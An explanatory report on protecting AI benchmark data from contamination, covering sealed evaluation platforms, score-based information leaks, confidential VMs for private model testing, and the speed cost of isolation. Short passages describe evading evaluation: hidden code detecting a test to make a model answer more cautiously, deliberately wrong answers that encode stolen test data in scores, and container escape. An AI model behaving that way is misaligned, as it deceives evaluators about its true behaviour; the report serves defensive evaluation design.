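Public test sets are difficult to keep out of training data. People quickly copy a new one to code repositories, forums and other datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out, and companies that collect text from the web then pick up the copies. Researchers also expose test questions when they send them to models through services that do not rule out training on users' messages. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this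 way. The survey counted about 4.7 million leaked items from 263 test sets.

A 2024 study found strong signs that test data had leaked into roughly half of 31 language models, according to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026).

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how training on test data affects scores in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. They trained dozens of language models from scratch, adding different numbers of copies of MATH, a widely used set of mathematics problems, to the training data. Scores rose with the number of copies and the size of the model, and jumped at around 100 copies. They also estimated the prediction error that would remain on the test no matter how far they scaled up the models. It fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316, so the most contaminated models had almost memorized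 the test.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) used 2,048 new programming tasks, each with one missing value and four options to choose from. The correct option was arbitrary, so a model could not work it out through skill. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. For every task, one version was therefore trained on the answer 64 times and the other was never trained on it.

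The versions that had not seen an answer were right about 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. Rewording the tasks barely reduced the average gain, from 6.33 points to 6.28. Moving them to a different database layout or programming interface reduced it to 4.05.

These figures are good evidence that exposure raises scores and that rewording a test does not remove the effect. They cannot be used to correct scores on real tests, because Singh's tasks measure only memory. A capable model answers many real questions correctly without having seen them, so exposure raises its score less.

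Contamination matters less to someone who only wants to know which model is best. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four popular tests. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect contamination, since one deliberately contaminated model fell 17 places on the reworded version of a set of school mathematics problems.

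Singh's results expose a weakness in this comparison, because a model that benefits equally from reworded questions would keep its place in both rankings. Xiao and Cheng partly address this with a second check against newly written questions, where the correlation was still 0.972. They also tested fairly old models, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. Their conclusion is reasonable for those models, but a hospital or a safety regulator needs to know how often a model is wrong, not just how it ranks. An inflated score misleads them even if every competitor's score is equally inflated.

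### How TIRA seals a contestant's program

Researchers often compare methods in competitions called shared tasks, where teams write programs for the same problem, such as detecting plagiarism. The organisers usually send out the test questions and keep only the answers secret, so a team can study the questions and adjust its program before submitting results.

TIRA, a platform that has hosted such competitions since 2012, keeps the questions hidden too. Each team originally got a virtual machine with administrator rights and access to the training data. When the team wanted to test its program, TIRA moved the machine into the "datalock" (Potthast, Gollub and colleagues, *TIRA Integrated Research Architecture*, 2019).

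1. **Clone the virtual machine.** The team keeps the original, which never comes into contact with the test data.
2. **Cut the clone's network.** The program cannot send anything out, and the team cannot log in to watch it.
3. **Attach the test data read-only.** The program can read the questions but cannot change them.
4. **Run the program.** TIRA stores whatever it produces.
5. **Delete the clone.** This also destroys any test data the program has left in caches, temporary files or hidden files.
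6. **Review the output.** The team cannot see it unless an organiser decides that it reveals nothing important about the test.

TIRA could also take a snapshot of the original machine and restore it afterwards, which has the same effect as deleting a clone.

The team still needs to know whether its program worked. In Potthast and colleagues' example, TIRA shows the last 100 characters of the program's messages and replaces the score with "XXX". It hides the running time and the size of the output until an organiser releases them. The organiser's review usually takes a few seconds, which is long enough to notice a crash or a program that prints the test questions, but far too short to find data hidden in output that looks normal.

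Organisers can make exceptions to the network ban. In one competition, the programs had to search a web archive too large to copy into every virtual machine, so the organisers let them contact one search engine. Under Lampson's rule, that search engine has to be trustworthy, because a program can put test data into the queries it sends.

Potthast and colleagues acknowledge that the datalock depends on the hypervisor and the operating systems being secure. For extremely sensitive data, such as medical records, they suggest that teams may have to work without any feedback.

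### Errors that nobody can see

A team that cannot see the test data has trouble finding out why its program failed. In 2013, before teams could start their own test runs, the organisers of one competition ran the submitted software themselves. They exchanged 1,493 emails with the teams to get 58 programs working. The emails dealt with 118 errors, about half of which occurred while a program was running. Of the 46 teams, 39 had at least one error.

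TIRA gave most of this work back to the teams. A team could run its program on the training data as often as it liked, with complete error messages, and start the blind run once everything worked. The organisers still had to explain errors that appeared only on the test data.

Some competitions remained difficult. In one in 2017, 35 teams asked for a virtual machine, but only five ran a program on the test data without errors. Potthast and colleagues mainly blame the huge dataset and the complicated set-up, because 21 of 51 teams succeeded in an easier task at the same event.

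Keeping the virtual machines also allowed organisers to run old programs on new data. They once tested programs that disguise an author's style against 44 author-identification programs submitted in earlier years. Testing old programs on new data prevents contamination more reliably than secrecy does, because an unchanged program cannot have been trained on a test written after it was finished.

### Why TIRA replaced virtual machines with Docker

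In 2023 TIRA switched from virtual machines to Docker containers. The old system ran on VirtualBox, a hypervisor best known for use on desktop computers. It often failed when it had to run many machines, and repairs sometimes took a lot of manual work. *Continuous Integration for Reproducible Shared Tasks with TIRA.io* (Fröbe et al., 2023) describes the replacement, built on Docker, Kubernetes and the software-management system GitLab, which many programmers already knew. Containers also take up less storage, and teams cannot change a program after submitting it.

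The new version still blocks network access, but it also separates the test questions from the answers. TIRA runs the team's program with only the questions. After the program finishes, TIRA copies in the answers, and a separate program calculates the score. The scoring program also runs without a network connection, because the organisers may not have written it.

*The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform (Extended Abstract)* (2024) reports that the new system handled 647 submissions from 71 teams in its first two competitions. When a team's software runs on hidden data, the team now learns only whether the run succeeded until an organiser releases more information, according to Fröbe (2024) in *TIRA for IR*.

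TIRA's move to containers supports the claim that they are easier to manage, but it is weak evidence that they are secure enough. TIRA switched for reliability and convenience, and most contestants are researchers who would risk their reputations by cheating. An attacker who knows of an unpublished kernel flaw could escape a container and look for the answers elsewhere on the host. An organiser offering a large prize, or testing on patient records, still has good reason to use a virtual machine.

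### TrojAI and code-execution competitions

TrojAI is a programme in which teams try to detect whether a trained model contains a hidden backdoor. NIST runs their software on models the teams have never seen. Each team submits a container, and NIST's *Submission* explains that the server runs it inside a virtual machine with no network connection. The test data are read-only, and for each model the program returns only the probability that it contains a backdoor. With the virtual machine, teams can keep their container tools, and a flaw in the kernel the container uses does not expose the host.

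NIST's *System Architecture* describes two queues for submitted containers. One runs a container on a small public dataset for up to 30 minutes so that the team can find mistakes. The other runs it on the hidden data for up to 36 hours and suppresses everything the program tries to log. Teams also have to wait between submissions.

DrivenData, a company that runs data science competitions, has offered a similar service since 2019. It runs submissions in containers on a Kubernetes cluster, with no network access and read-only test data. Gibboni (2021) explains in *A peek inside DrivenData's code execution competitions* that hiding the test images stops contestants from labeling them all by hand and submitting the results as a program's work, which is feasible when the test set is small.

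| | Boundary around the program | What the team can learn from a run on hidden data |
|---|---|---|
| TIRA until 2022 | Virtual machine | A short extract from the program's messages; more if an organiser releases it |
| TIRA since 2023 | Container | Whether the run succeeded; more if an organiser releases it |
| TrojAI | Container inside a virtual machine | The score and a detailed table of errors, but no messages from the program |
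| DrivenData | Container | The score, on a live leaderboard |

All of these services cut the program's network connection, so what they report back to the team matters more than which boundary they use.

### Information that leaks through scores

Even a perfectly sealed virtual machine leaks whatever the evaluator publishes about the run. A test with 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible scores, so an exact score carries at most

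log₂ 1,001 ≈ 10 bits.

A hundred submissions could therefore carry up to 997 bits, just short of the 1,000 needed for the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A team could try to work out the answers by comparing the scores of slightly different programs. A program that can already answer most of the questions correctly could also get a chosen number wrong on purpose, so that its score encodes information it has read.

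In practice, a score usually gives less information. If a program guesses at random, nearly all of its scores fall close to 500 out of 1,000, so each score gives about 6 bits on average. A team that submitted random guesses would need at least 166 submissions to learn every answer.

A team can also gain from repeated submissions without trying to cheat. Suppose it submits 100 versions of a program, each of which would get 80% of such questions right in the long run, and their errors are unrelated. The luckiest version will score about 83%. If the team reports only that version, it gains about as much as Singh's least affected model did from having seen the answers. Trask and colleagues cite an AI company that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and then published the best one.

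The simplest remedy is to allow few submissions. Rounding the score helps less than one might expect, because a score in whole percentage points still has 101 possible values. In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a better method, called the Ladder. The organiser compares each new score a with the team's best published score b and chooses a minimum step η. The team sees

- a, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, if a > b + η;
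- b again in all other cases.

A team whose change is tiny or makes the model worse sees the same score as before and learns very little. Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step, the published best score stays close to the true one even after a great many submissions. But a real improvement smaller than the step does not show.

The table gives the most a team could learn from a 1,000-question test. The Ladder row assumes that the team already has a published score of 80% and that the step is one percentage point.

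| What the team sees after each run | 5 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 50 bits | 997 bits |
| Score in whole percentage points | 33 bits | 666 bits |
| Only whether the program passed | 5 bits | 100 bits |
| A score from the Ladder | 16 bits | 75 bits |
| Exact score and 100 characters of messages | 3,335 bits | 66,700 bits |

Error messages are by far the worst leak, because the program can write test data directly into them. A hundred ordinary keyboard characters can carry about 657 bits, as much information as 65 exact scores. TIRA's organisers can close this channel, and NIST closes it by default on hidden data.

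NIST's table of errors reveals more than a single score would. It lists the number of correct and false alarms at 101 thresholds. Two neighbouring rows differ only because of the models whose estimated probability of containing a backdoor falls between those thresholds. If there are few such models, a team could use the difference to work out which of them contain a backdoor. The wait between submissions limits how often a team can do this but doesn't prevent it.

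These leaks are a greater threat to the ranking of contestants than to future training data. If each of the 1,000 questions is 500 characters long, the full text is about 4 million bits, and sending it would take about 400,000 exact scores. An evaluator who suppresses messages can therefore publish scores without much risk of leaking the questions.

### When the model is secret as well

TIRA, TrojAI and DrivenData all require contestants to hand over a working program. But a company that has spent heavily on training a model will rarely give its weights to an outside evaluator, and an evaluator who uses the company's hosted service has to send the company every test question. Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research India built TRUCE, an open-source system that supports five ways of testing a model while keeping the test data private.

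| Who runs the test | Who else sees the questions or the weights | What both sides have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The model's owner, through its hosted service | The owner sees the questions | The owner will not train on them |
| The test's owner, on a model that anyone can download | Everyone can see the weights | The test's owner reports the results honestly |
| A third party | The third party sees both | The third party keeps both secret |
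| A confidential VM with a GPU | Nobody | The chip makers and the attested software |
| Both owners, with a cryptographic protocol | Nobody, though both know the model's design | Both follow the protocol |

The cryptographic protocol doesn't require trust in any operator or chip maker, but it is slow. The researchers tried three of these arrangements with Llama 2, a language model with seven billion weights, and a test of 5,153 passages. At the speeds they measured, the full test would take about four and a half minutes on a third party's ordinary machine and only a few seconds longer in a confidential one. With the cryptographic protocol, it would take more than 17 hours, and the two owners would have to exchange 199 terabytes of data. For now, a confidential VM is the only practical choice for a large model if neither side trusts the other or a third party.

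Private tests create another problem, which is that outsiders cannot see whether the questions are any good. Rajore and colleagues suggest letting an auditor check a random sample. If fewer than 95% of the questions are sound, the chance that 100 randomly chosen ones all pass is less than

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006.

A dishonest owner might replace bad questions after learning which ones the auditor has picked. To prevent this, the owner first publishes a cryptographic commitment to every question, which fixes the question's content without revealing it. The auditor then picks 100 questions, and the owner reveals them along with the keys needed to check them against their commitments. A confidential VM can check the same commitments during the test, so the owner cannot show the auditor one set of questions and use another. The drawback is that the auditor sees 100 questions.

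Medical test data may be patient records that a hospital cannot send anywhere. MedPerf, a platform from the AI testing consortium MLCommons, lets hospitals evaluate a model on records that never leave the institution. This protects the patients, but a hospital that runs the model on its own machines could normally copy the model. According to Trask and colleagues, MedPerf has since tested encrypted models for medical images inside Google's confidential VMs, which also protects the models.

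### The Double Blind Evals pilot

Trask and colleagues tried to keep both a commercial model and a safety test secret. They evaluated Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate questions that no model had ever processed. AILuminate is an MLCommons test of whether models give dangerous answers about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, an institute that promotes independent checks of AI systems, was the evaluator. Both the model and the questions went into a confidential VM on Google Cloud with one NVIDIA H100 GPU.

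A 2024 pilot with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute used the same basic design. It tested only GPT-2, an old public model, on five questions from an existing dataset, so neither side had much to protect. The new pilot used assets that both sides wanted to protect.

The protocol runs on PySyft, software from the privacy organisation OpenMined.

1. The model's owner prepares the weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator prepares the questions and the code that analyses the answers.
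2. One side starts the confidential VM and pays for it. That side can switch the machine off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side checks the machine's attestation for itself.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side can upload a dummy version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
5. Both sides upload their real data and code, and may black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
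6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves or rejects it.
7. If both approve, the machine runs the evaluation and sends the results to whoever the two sides have agreed should get them.

The blacked-out code is a problem in step 6, because the evaluator cannot approve code that might copy the questions and send them to the model's owner. An allowlist solves this. Even secret code is built from basic operations that are not secret, such as adding two arrays of numbers. A checking program inside the confidential VM confirms that the hidden parts use only listed operations from open-source libraries such as PyTorch. None of these operations can use the network, so no combination of them can send data out.

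The allowlist restricts how hidden code communicates but not what it calculates. Hidden code could still detect that it is being tested and make the model answer more cautiously than usual. It could also encode information in the results. The evaluator therefore has to decide carefully which results the model's owner may see, as TIRA's organisers do with scores.

The pilot showed that such an evaluation is possible with a commercial model, and a second run used private questions from Singapore's AI safety institute. Trask and colleagues do not publish the model's scores, so outsiders cannot compare them with scores from ordinary tests. The legal agreements and the code review were more difficult than the computing.

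The allowlist did not cover some of Google's code, which stayed hidden without passing the check because rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also cannot fully reproduce the operating system image Google supplies for these machines, because building it requires Google's private signing keys.

A more serious weakness is that the model's owner and the cloud provider were both part of Google. The cloud provider's services also signed and verified the attestation. Google also has physical access to the server, which matters because researchers have broken similar protection with cheap equipment.

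The arrangement is still better than sending the questions to an ordinary hosted service. Test questions are most likely to reach a training set by accident, for example if an engineer includes the wrong log file. The confidential VM makes this much less likely because the questions never enter Google's normal logs. It gives much weaker protection against Google deliberately obtaining the questions, and an evaluator worried about that should insist on another company's cloud.

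### After the test data become public

A sandbox cannot make a published test secret again, because nobody can find all the copies. Moving the original file to a locked server also does not remove the answers from a model that has already trained on them. Developers may also ask for the data directly. Fröbe reproduces an email in which an OpenAI employee asked the organisers of a search competition for its topic descriptions and for details of how people had scored the results. The employee did not mention training in the email, but the request shows how hard it is for organisers to control what happens to material after they share it.

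A new test can also be partly public from the start. Rajore and colleagues give the example of tests translated from English into other languages. A model trained on the English version may have learned the answers even if the translation has stayed secret.

An evaluator with a public test can reasonably write new questions and use the old test only for comparison with earlier results. Another reasonable option is to estimate how much contamination matters by testing the same models on newly written questions of the same kind, as Xiao and Cheng did in their second check. The reworded questions they used in their main comparison take less work to produce but are less reliable. When they tested models that had trained on the reworded questions, they detected no contamination by comparing the original and reworded versions, but did detect it by comparing with new questions.

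### Experiments that could show how far to trust blind evaluations

To test whether a confidential VM protects test questions better than a contract does, an evaluator could randomly split a large set of new questions into two equal groups. It would send one group to a company's hosted model under an ordinary contract that forbids logging, and use the other only inside a confidential VM. When the company released its next model, the evaluator would test it on both groups. A higher score on the questions sent to the hosted model would suggest that the contract had failed. If the new model answered about 50% of the questions correctly, the evaluator would need roughly 4,400 questions in each group to reliably detect a difference of three percentage points.

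Organisers of sealed platforms could test for leaks by hiding a random secret in the test data and having professional testers submit a program that tries to extract it. The organisers would count how many bits the testers recovered in a month from scores, error messages and file names. Running the same trial in a container and in a virtual machine would show how much protection the virtual machine adds. If the testers recovered the same amount from both, organisers should limit feedback before paying for stronger isolation.

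The Double Blind Evals team could remove the main doubts about its pilot by repeating it on a cloud unconnected to the model's owner and checking all the hidden code. The evaluator would also need proof that the model in the confidential VM is the one the public uses, since nothing in the protocol stops a company from submitting a more cautious version. The owner could publish a hash of the weights before the test, and attested machines could confirm that the weights match it during the evaluation and in the public service.

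## What isolation costs in speed

In published measurements, isolated machine learning jobs run anywhere from slightly faster than normal to more than 40 times slower. Most of this spread comes from differences in hardware, workload and baseline, so a percentage slowdown is hard to interpret without knowing all three.

The reported slowdown also depends on how researchers calculate the percentage. If a server handles 100 requests a second without isolation and 80 with it, its throughput falls by 20%, but the same work takes 25% longer. Both figures are correct, so sellers and critics can each quote the one that suits them.

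### Ordinary virtual machines

In *MaLV-OS*, Bitchebe and Balmau (2025) trained three models on a server with eight NVIDIA V100 GPUs, first directly on the hardware and then in a KVM virtual machine with GPU passthrough. Both setups had 64 processor cores and 256 gigabytes of memory. The models outlined kidney tumours in 3D scans, found objects in photographs and transcribed speech. Training took 13% longer on average in the virtual machine, across all three models and runs with one to eight GPUs. Training the kidney tumour model on all eight GPUs took 37% longer.

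The slowdown probably came from preprocessing rather than the GPUs, because a guest with passthrough operates the card directly. Before a GPU can train on a scan, the CPU has to load the file and convert it into a suitable form. Virtualization slows this work, and extra GPUs don't speed it up.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a job spends 10 hours on preprocessing and then 80 hours on GPU work with one card. If the virtual machine makes preprocessing take 40% longer but doesn't slow the GPU work, the job takes 94 hours instead of 90, or about 4% longer. With eight GPUs, the GPU work takes 10 hours, so the same four extra hours lengthen the job from 20 hours to 24, or by 20%.

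With 13% overhead, a job that needs 100 hours on eight GPUs without virtualization would take 113 hours in a virtual machine, or 104 extra GPU-hours. At the $24.48 an hour that Bitchebe and Balmau quote for an AWS server with eight V100s, the extra time would cost about $318. With 37% overhead, the job would need 296 extra GPU-hours, which would cost about $906. The 13% figure is probably too low for this example because it includes runs with fewer GPUs, where the overhead was smaller.

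Earlier studies, most over ten years old, found that passthrough had almost no overhead. IBM came close to that result on newer hardware. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (Gershon, Seelam and colleagues, 2024) compared KVM virtual machines with bare servers that each had eight A100 GPUs. A translation model trained at 147,000 words per second on the bare server and 140,000 in the virtual machine, a difference of about 5%. The difference was no larger in any of the other tests, which included the language models BERT-Large and T5. Some jobs ran slightly faster in the virtual machine, because IBM had set it to manage memory in larger pages than the bare server used.

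IBM's virtual machines performed poorly with default settings, and tuning made their network communication 2 to 10 times faster. The engineers gave the guest operating system information about which processor cores and memory were closest to which GPU, and let the network cards exchange data directly with the GPUs.

Bitchebe and Balmau list no such tuning in their set-up. Their virtual machine also read its training data through storage shared with the physical server, which may have caused some of the delay. Most of the models IBM names process text, which usually needs much less preprocessing than 3D scans. Bitchebe and Balmau expected the gap to grow on newer GPUs such as the A100, but IBM's results on that card do not support this.

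IBM sells virtual machines, so it benefits from reporting a low figure, but it also trains its own models on them and would suffer from any slowdown itself. A team that trains language models can reasonably expect a well-tuned virtual machine to slow its training by no more than about 5%. A team that trains on images or scans should first check whether its GPUs are waiting for data. If they are, it can preprocess the data in advance or use software such as NVIDIA's DALI to preprocess it on the GPU.

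### gVisor and microVMs

gVisor's developers claim "negligible" overhead for jobs that spend most of their time on the GPU. The claim is plausible, because gVisor only forwards commands to the host's driver, and the GPU then works at its normal speed. But the developers give no measurements to support it.

gVisor should slow a program more if it makes many system calls, since gVisor has to handle each one itself. A program that multiplies numbers on the processor makes few calls and should barely slow down. Opening thousands of small image files takes many calls, so training on images may slow down under gVisor because the GPUs have to wait for data, much as they do in a virtual machine.

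MicroVMs mainly add start-up time and memory use. Agache and colleagues reported in 2020 that Firecracker could start a minimal Linux guest and begin running the customer's program in less than 125 milliseconds. A delay of that length adds about an eighth to a task that runs for one second, but only 0.02% to a programming task that takes ten minutes. In reinforcement learning, operators can avoid some of the wait by starting the next sandbox before they need it.

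Firecracker added about 3 megabytes of memory per guest and QEMU added about 131, in addition to the memory for the guest's own kernel and programs.

The simulated disk performed worse, handling about 13,000 small reads per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. A cloud function that reads a few files would hardly be affected, but a job that reads training examples from many small files could be much slower. An operator should measure the current version before relying on these 2020 figures.

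### How encryption slows down a GPU

A confidential VM's GPU still calculates at its normal speed. The delay comes mainly from encrypting and decrypting the data that travel between it and the processor. If a job computes for C seconds and moves b bytes, then

slowdown = (C + b / E) / (C + b / P),

where E is the encrypted bandwidth and P is the plain bandwidth, both in bytes per second. A result of 1 means no slowdown, and 1.5 means that the job takes 50% longer.

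*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of Confidential.ai, gives the bandwidths, measured on NVIDIA B200 GPUs in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX.

| Size of transfer | Encrypted bandwidth | Time per transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kilobytes | 0.13 gigabytes per second | 32 microseconds |
| 64 kilobytes | 1.86 | 35 microseconds |
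| 1 megabyte | 7.21 | 145 microseconds |
| 64 megabytes | 9.64 | 7 milliseconds |

Small transfers are inefficient because each one has a fixed delay, so sending 64 kilobytes takes hardly longer than sending 4. With encryption, large transfers level off at about 10 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 without it. One CPU core does the encryption for each GPU, and running more threads doesn't help. With 16 threads, transfers to the GPU slowed from 10.2 gigabytes per second to 5.4.

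Take a small transfer of 64 kilobytes, followed by 20 milliseconds of computing. Encryption increases the transfer time from about 0.001 milliseconds to 0.035, so

slowdown = (20 + 0.035) / (20 + 0.001) ≈ 1.002.

The plain figure here assumes the bandwidth of a large transfer, which exaggerates the difference, but the cost is still only 0.2%.

Now take a model of 16 gigabytes that the GPU loads, uses for two seconds and then discards:

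slowdown = (2 + 16 / 9.64) / (2 + 16 / 51.6) ≈ 1.58.

If the GPU uses the same model for ten minutes, the slowdown falls to a factor of about 1.002. The slowdown depends much less on the amount of data than on how long the GPU works on it before needing more.

These results could be too optimistic, because Asad and Grunseid elsewhere give the encrypted speed as only 3.5 gigabytes per second. At that speed, the two-second job would take 2.8 times as long as without encryption, while the ten-minute job would still take less than 1% longer.

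The formula also leaves out the time it takes to send commands. On a single B200, each command took about 3.5 microseconds without confidential mode and 15.7 with it. In one test, each step of generating text needed about 185 commands, so the extra 12 microseconds per command added more than two milliseconds per step. When the GPU served eight requests at once with a nine-billion-weight model, this increased the time per step by half, from 4.5 milliseconds to 6.8.

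Programmers can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a sequence of commands once and then submitting it as a single unit, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph. In an artificial test with about 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long when the program sent the commands separately, but only 4% longer when it used a graph.

### Is the slowdown below 5%?

Supporters of confidential VMs often put the cost for GPU work below 5%. Several groups have measured it for models that answer queries.

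*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of three language models on one H100 and one H200. The lead researchers work for Phala Network, which sells confidential computing. *Confidential LLM Inference*, from ETH Zurich, also includes tests on H100s.

In July 2026, Wang, Waqas and Smith reported less favourable results in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. The researchers, at Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, rented an H100 from Google Cloud and sent requests to two models at a fixed rate.

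*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) studied a more demanding case, in which three models shared one H100, which held only one at a time.

The table gives these results, and those of Asad and Grunseid, as the percentage of throughput that a server loses in confidential mode. Wang and colleagues report larger percentages for the same measurements because they divide the drop by the throughput in confidential mode, which is lower. For example, they report a gap of 17.7% for Mistral-7B, whose throughput fell 15.0%, from 1,459 tokens per second to 1,239.

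| Hardware and job | Source | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 or H200; 70 billion weights, one request at a time | Zhu and colleagues | 0–2% |
| One H100 or H200; 8 and 14 billion weights, one request at a time | Zhu and colleagues | 5–9% |
| One H100; language models | *Confidential LLM Inference* | 4–8% |
| One H100; Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, fixed request rate | Wang and colleagues | 15.0% and 17.5% |
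| One H100; three models taking turns | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | 31–41% |
| One B200; 8 billion weights, standard software | Asad and Grunseid | 34–39% |
| One B200; 72 billion weights, modified software | Asad and Grunseid | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Eight B200s; 229 billion weights, long answers | Asad and Grunseid | About 3% |
| Eight B200s; same model, short answers | Asad and Grunseid | 14% |

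The claim holds for some large models and for carefully tuned Blackwell servers, but it is wrong as a general statement about confidential GPUs. A buyer who plans for a 5% loss in speed could end up with far too few servers.

Zhu and colleagues found that larger models lost less speed, but Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B lost more than the smaller Mistral-7B. This is probably because Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about three billion of its 30 billion weights for each token. It therefore needs less computing per token than Mistral-7B, and fixed overheads make up more of its running time.

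The result for the model with 70 billion weights may also understate the slowdown from isolation. That model produced only about 2.5 tokens per second on the H100, so a small delay would have added relatively little to the time for each token. The same delay might be noticeable in a faster set-up.

Larger batches and longer inputs both increase the computing time for each transfer. The ETH Zurich researchers found that the slowdown from isolation shrank with both, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern for an eight-billion-weight model on an H200.

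Users may notice the delay before the first token more than a fall in throughput. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, this delay grew by 18% to 26% for the two smaller models. For the smallest model on the H100, however, it rose only from 24 to 29 milliseconds, a difference nobody would notice in a conversation.

To test busy servers, Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress and gradually raised it. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the confidential server reached its limit of 0.84 requests per second at 32 simultaneous requests. The ordinary server reached 1.01 at 40, so an operator would need about 20% more confidential GPUs to do the same work. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds on the confidential server and 2.9 on the ordinary one, because only the confidential server had reached its limit. An operator who tests only at low load would miss this difference.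 Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

**Swapping models.** The three models in Martínez Ibarra and colleagues' tests took up 16 to 27 gigabytes each, and the GPU had to load one again whenever the server switched to it. Confidential mode slowed this loading but not the processing of requests once a model was in place, as the formula predicts for large transfers followed by little computing. With a deadline of 40 seconds, the confidential server completed about 50% of requests on time and the ordinary one about 70%. With 80 seconds, both completed more than 90%. Confidential mode may therefore be adequate for processing invoices overnight on a shared GPU, but a poor choice for a chatbot that has to swap models. Keeping each model on its own GPU avoids the problem but requires more GPUs.

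The large loss on a single B200 came mainly from how the serving software returned each token to the processor. Normally, the GPU starts on the next token while the processor is still copying the last one. In confidential mode, the copy blocked all other work, so the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. The extra idle time also reduced its power draw.

Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread. Their best results afterwards were for a model with 72 billion weights, but the losses of 34% to 39% were for one with eight billion. The larger model needs more computing per token and would probably have lost less anyway, so comparing these results exaggerates the benefit of the change. Another of their single-GPU tests is better evidence, because the time per token fell from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63 and matched the speed without confidential mode. When they wrote, the standard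 releases of the serving programs did not include this change, so a customer who installs one of those releases could lose a third of the GPU's throughput rather than 1%.

When a model runs on several Blackwell GPUs, encryption slows short answers proportionally more than long ones. The GPUs exchange encrypted data as they work, mostly while processing the prompt, and a long answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens. In single runs on eight GPUs, the speed loss fell from 14% for answers of 256 tokens to about 1% for answers of 2,048. In repeated runs, the loss for the longer answers was closer to 3%.

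Using four GPUs instead of eight also reduced the loss, to 1.5%, and the server still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput. The loss also depends on how the operator divides the model among the GPUs. When the GPUs shared the calculations that relate the words of a prompt to each other, the loss grew from 9% to 14.5% as the prompt grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With a different model, where each GPU did those calculations separately, the loss fell from 11% to 2%.

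Confidential.ai's name suggests that it has a stake in the technology, and NVIDIA, which also reports low overheads for Blackwell, certainly does. Their agreement is therefore encouraging but not independent confirmation. But the paper is unusually open about the settings that perform badly, which makes its favourable results easier to believe.

### Training on several GPUs

In data-parallel training, each GPU has a copy of the model and trains on different examples. After each batch, the GPUs combine the weight changes they computed so that all the copies stay identical. To keep these changes secret from the host, the GPUs have to encrypt everything they exchange.

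Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, worked out how quickly this adds up. In the usual method, the GPUs form a ring and pass pieces of data to their neighbours. With n GPUs, one exchange takes n − 1 steps to add the changes together and another n − 1 to distribute the result. Each GPU encrypts once and decrypts once per step. If a batch requires k exchanges, each GPU therefore performs

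4k(n − 1)

encryptions and decryptions. On four GPUs, the image-recognition model ResNet-50 needed 5 exchanges and 60 of these operations. GPT-2 XL, an old language model, needed 142 exchanges and 1,704 operations.

On four GPUs, training took 8.68 times as long on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. Lee and colleagues then combined the changes into fewer, larger messages. Ordinary training uses smaller messages so that more of the communication overlaps with computing. Larger messages lose some of that overlap, but they reduced the slowdown for GPT-2 XL to 3.03 times on four GPUs and 1.62 times on two.

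These figures come from an emulation. NVIDIA had not released the drivers needed for this kind of training, so the researchers wrote their own encryption programs for the GPUs. With a single GPU, the emulation came within about 1% of a real confidential H100 for the language models and within 16% for the image models. The researchers could not use a single-GPU test to check whether the emulation also matched NVIDIA's encryption between GPUs. GPT-2 XL was also an extreme case, because each GPU processed only one example at a time and had little computing to do between exchanges of data.

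Asad and Grunseid measured training on eight real B200s.

| Model and number format | Time per step without confidential mode | With confidential mode | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, only some of them active for each token | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 11% |

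They divided the work among the GPUs differently from Lee and colleagues, so the two studies do not test the same thing. For a team that plans to train on Blackwell, the measured results are still a much better guide. The emulation is useful mainly for showing which jobs are at risk, which are those whose GPUs exchange many small messages and do little computing in between.

Neither set of figures applies to an eight-GPU Hopper server, where the cards exchange plain data.

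The baseline in Asad and Grunseid's tests is an ordinary virtual machine, not a bare server, so the customer pays for virtualization as well. If a tuned virtual machine adds 5% and encryption adds 13%, a job that takes 100 hours on a bare server takes

100 × 1.05 × 1.13 ≈ 119 hours.

On eight GPUs, that is about 149 extra GPU-hours.

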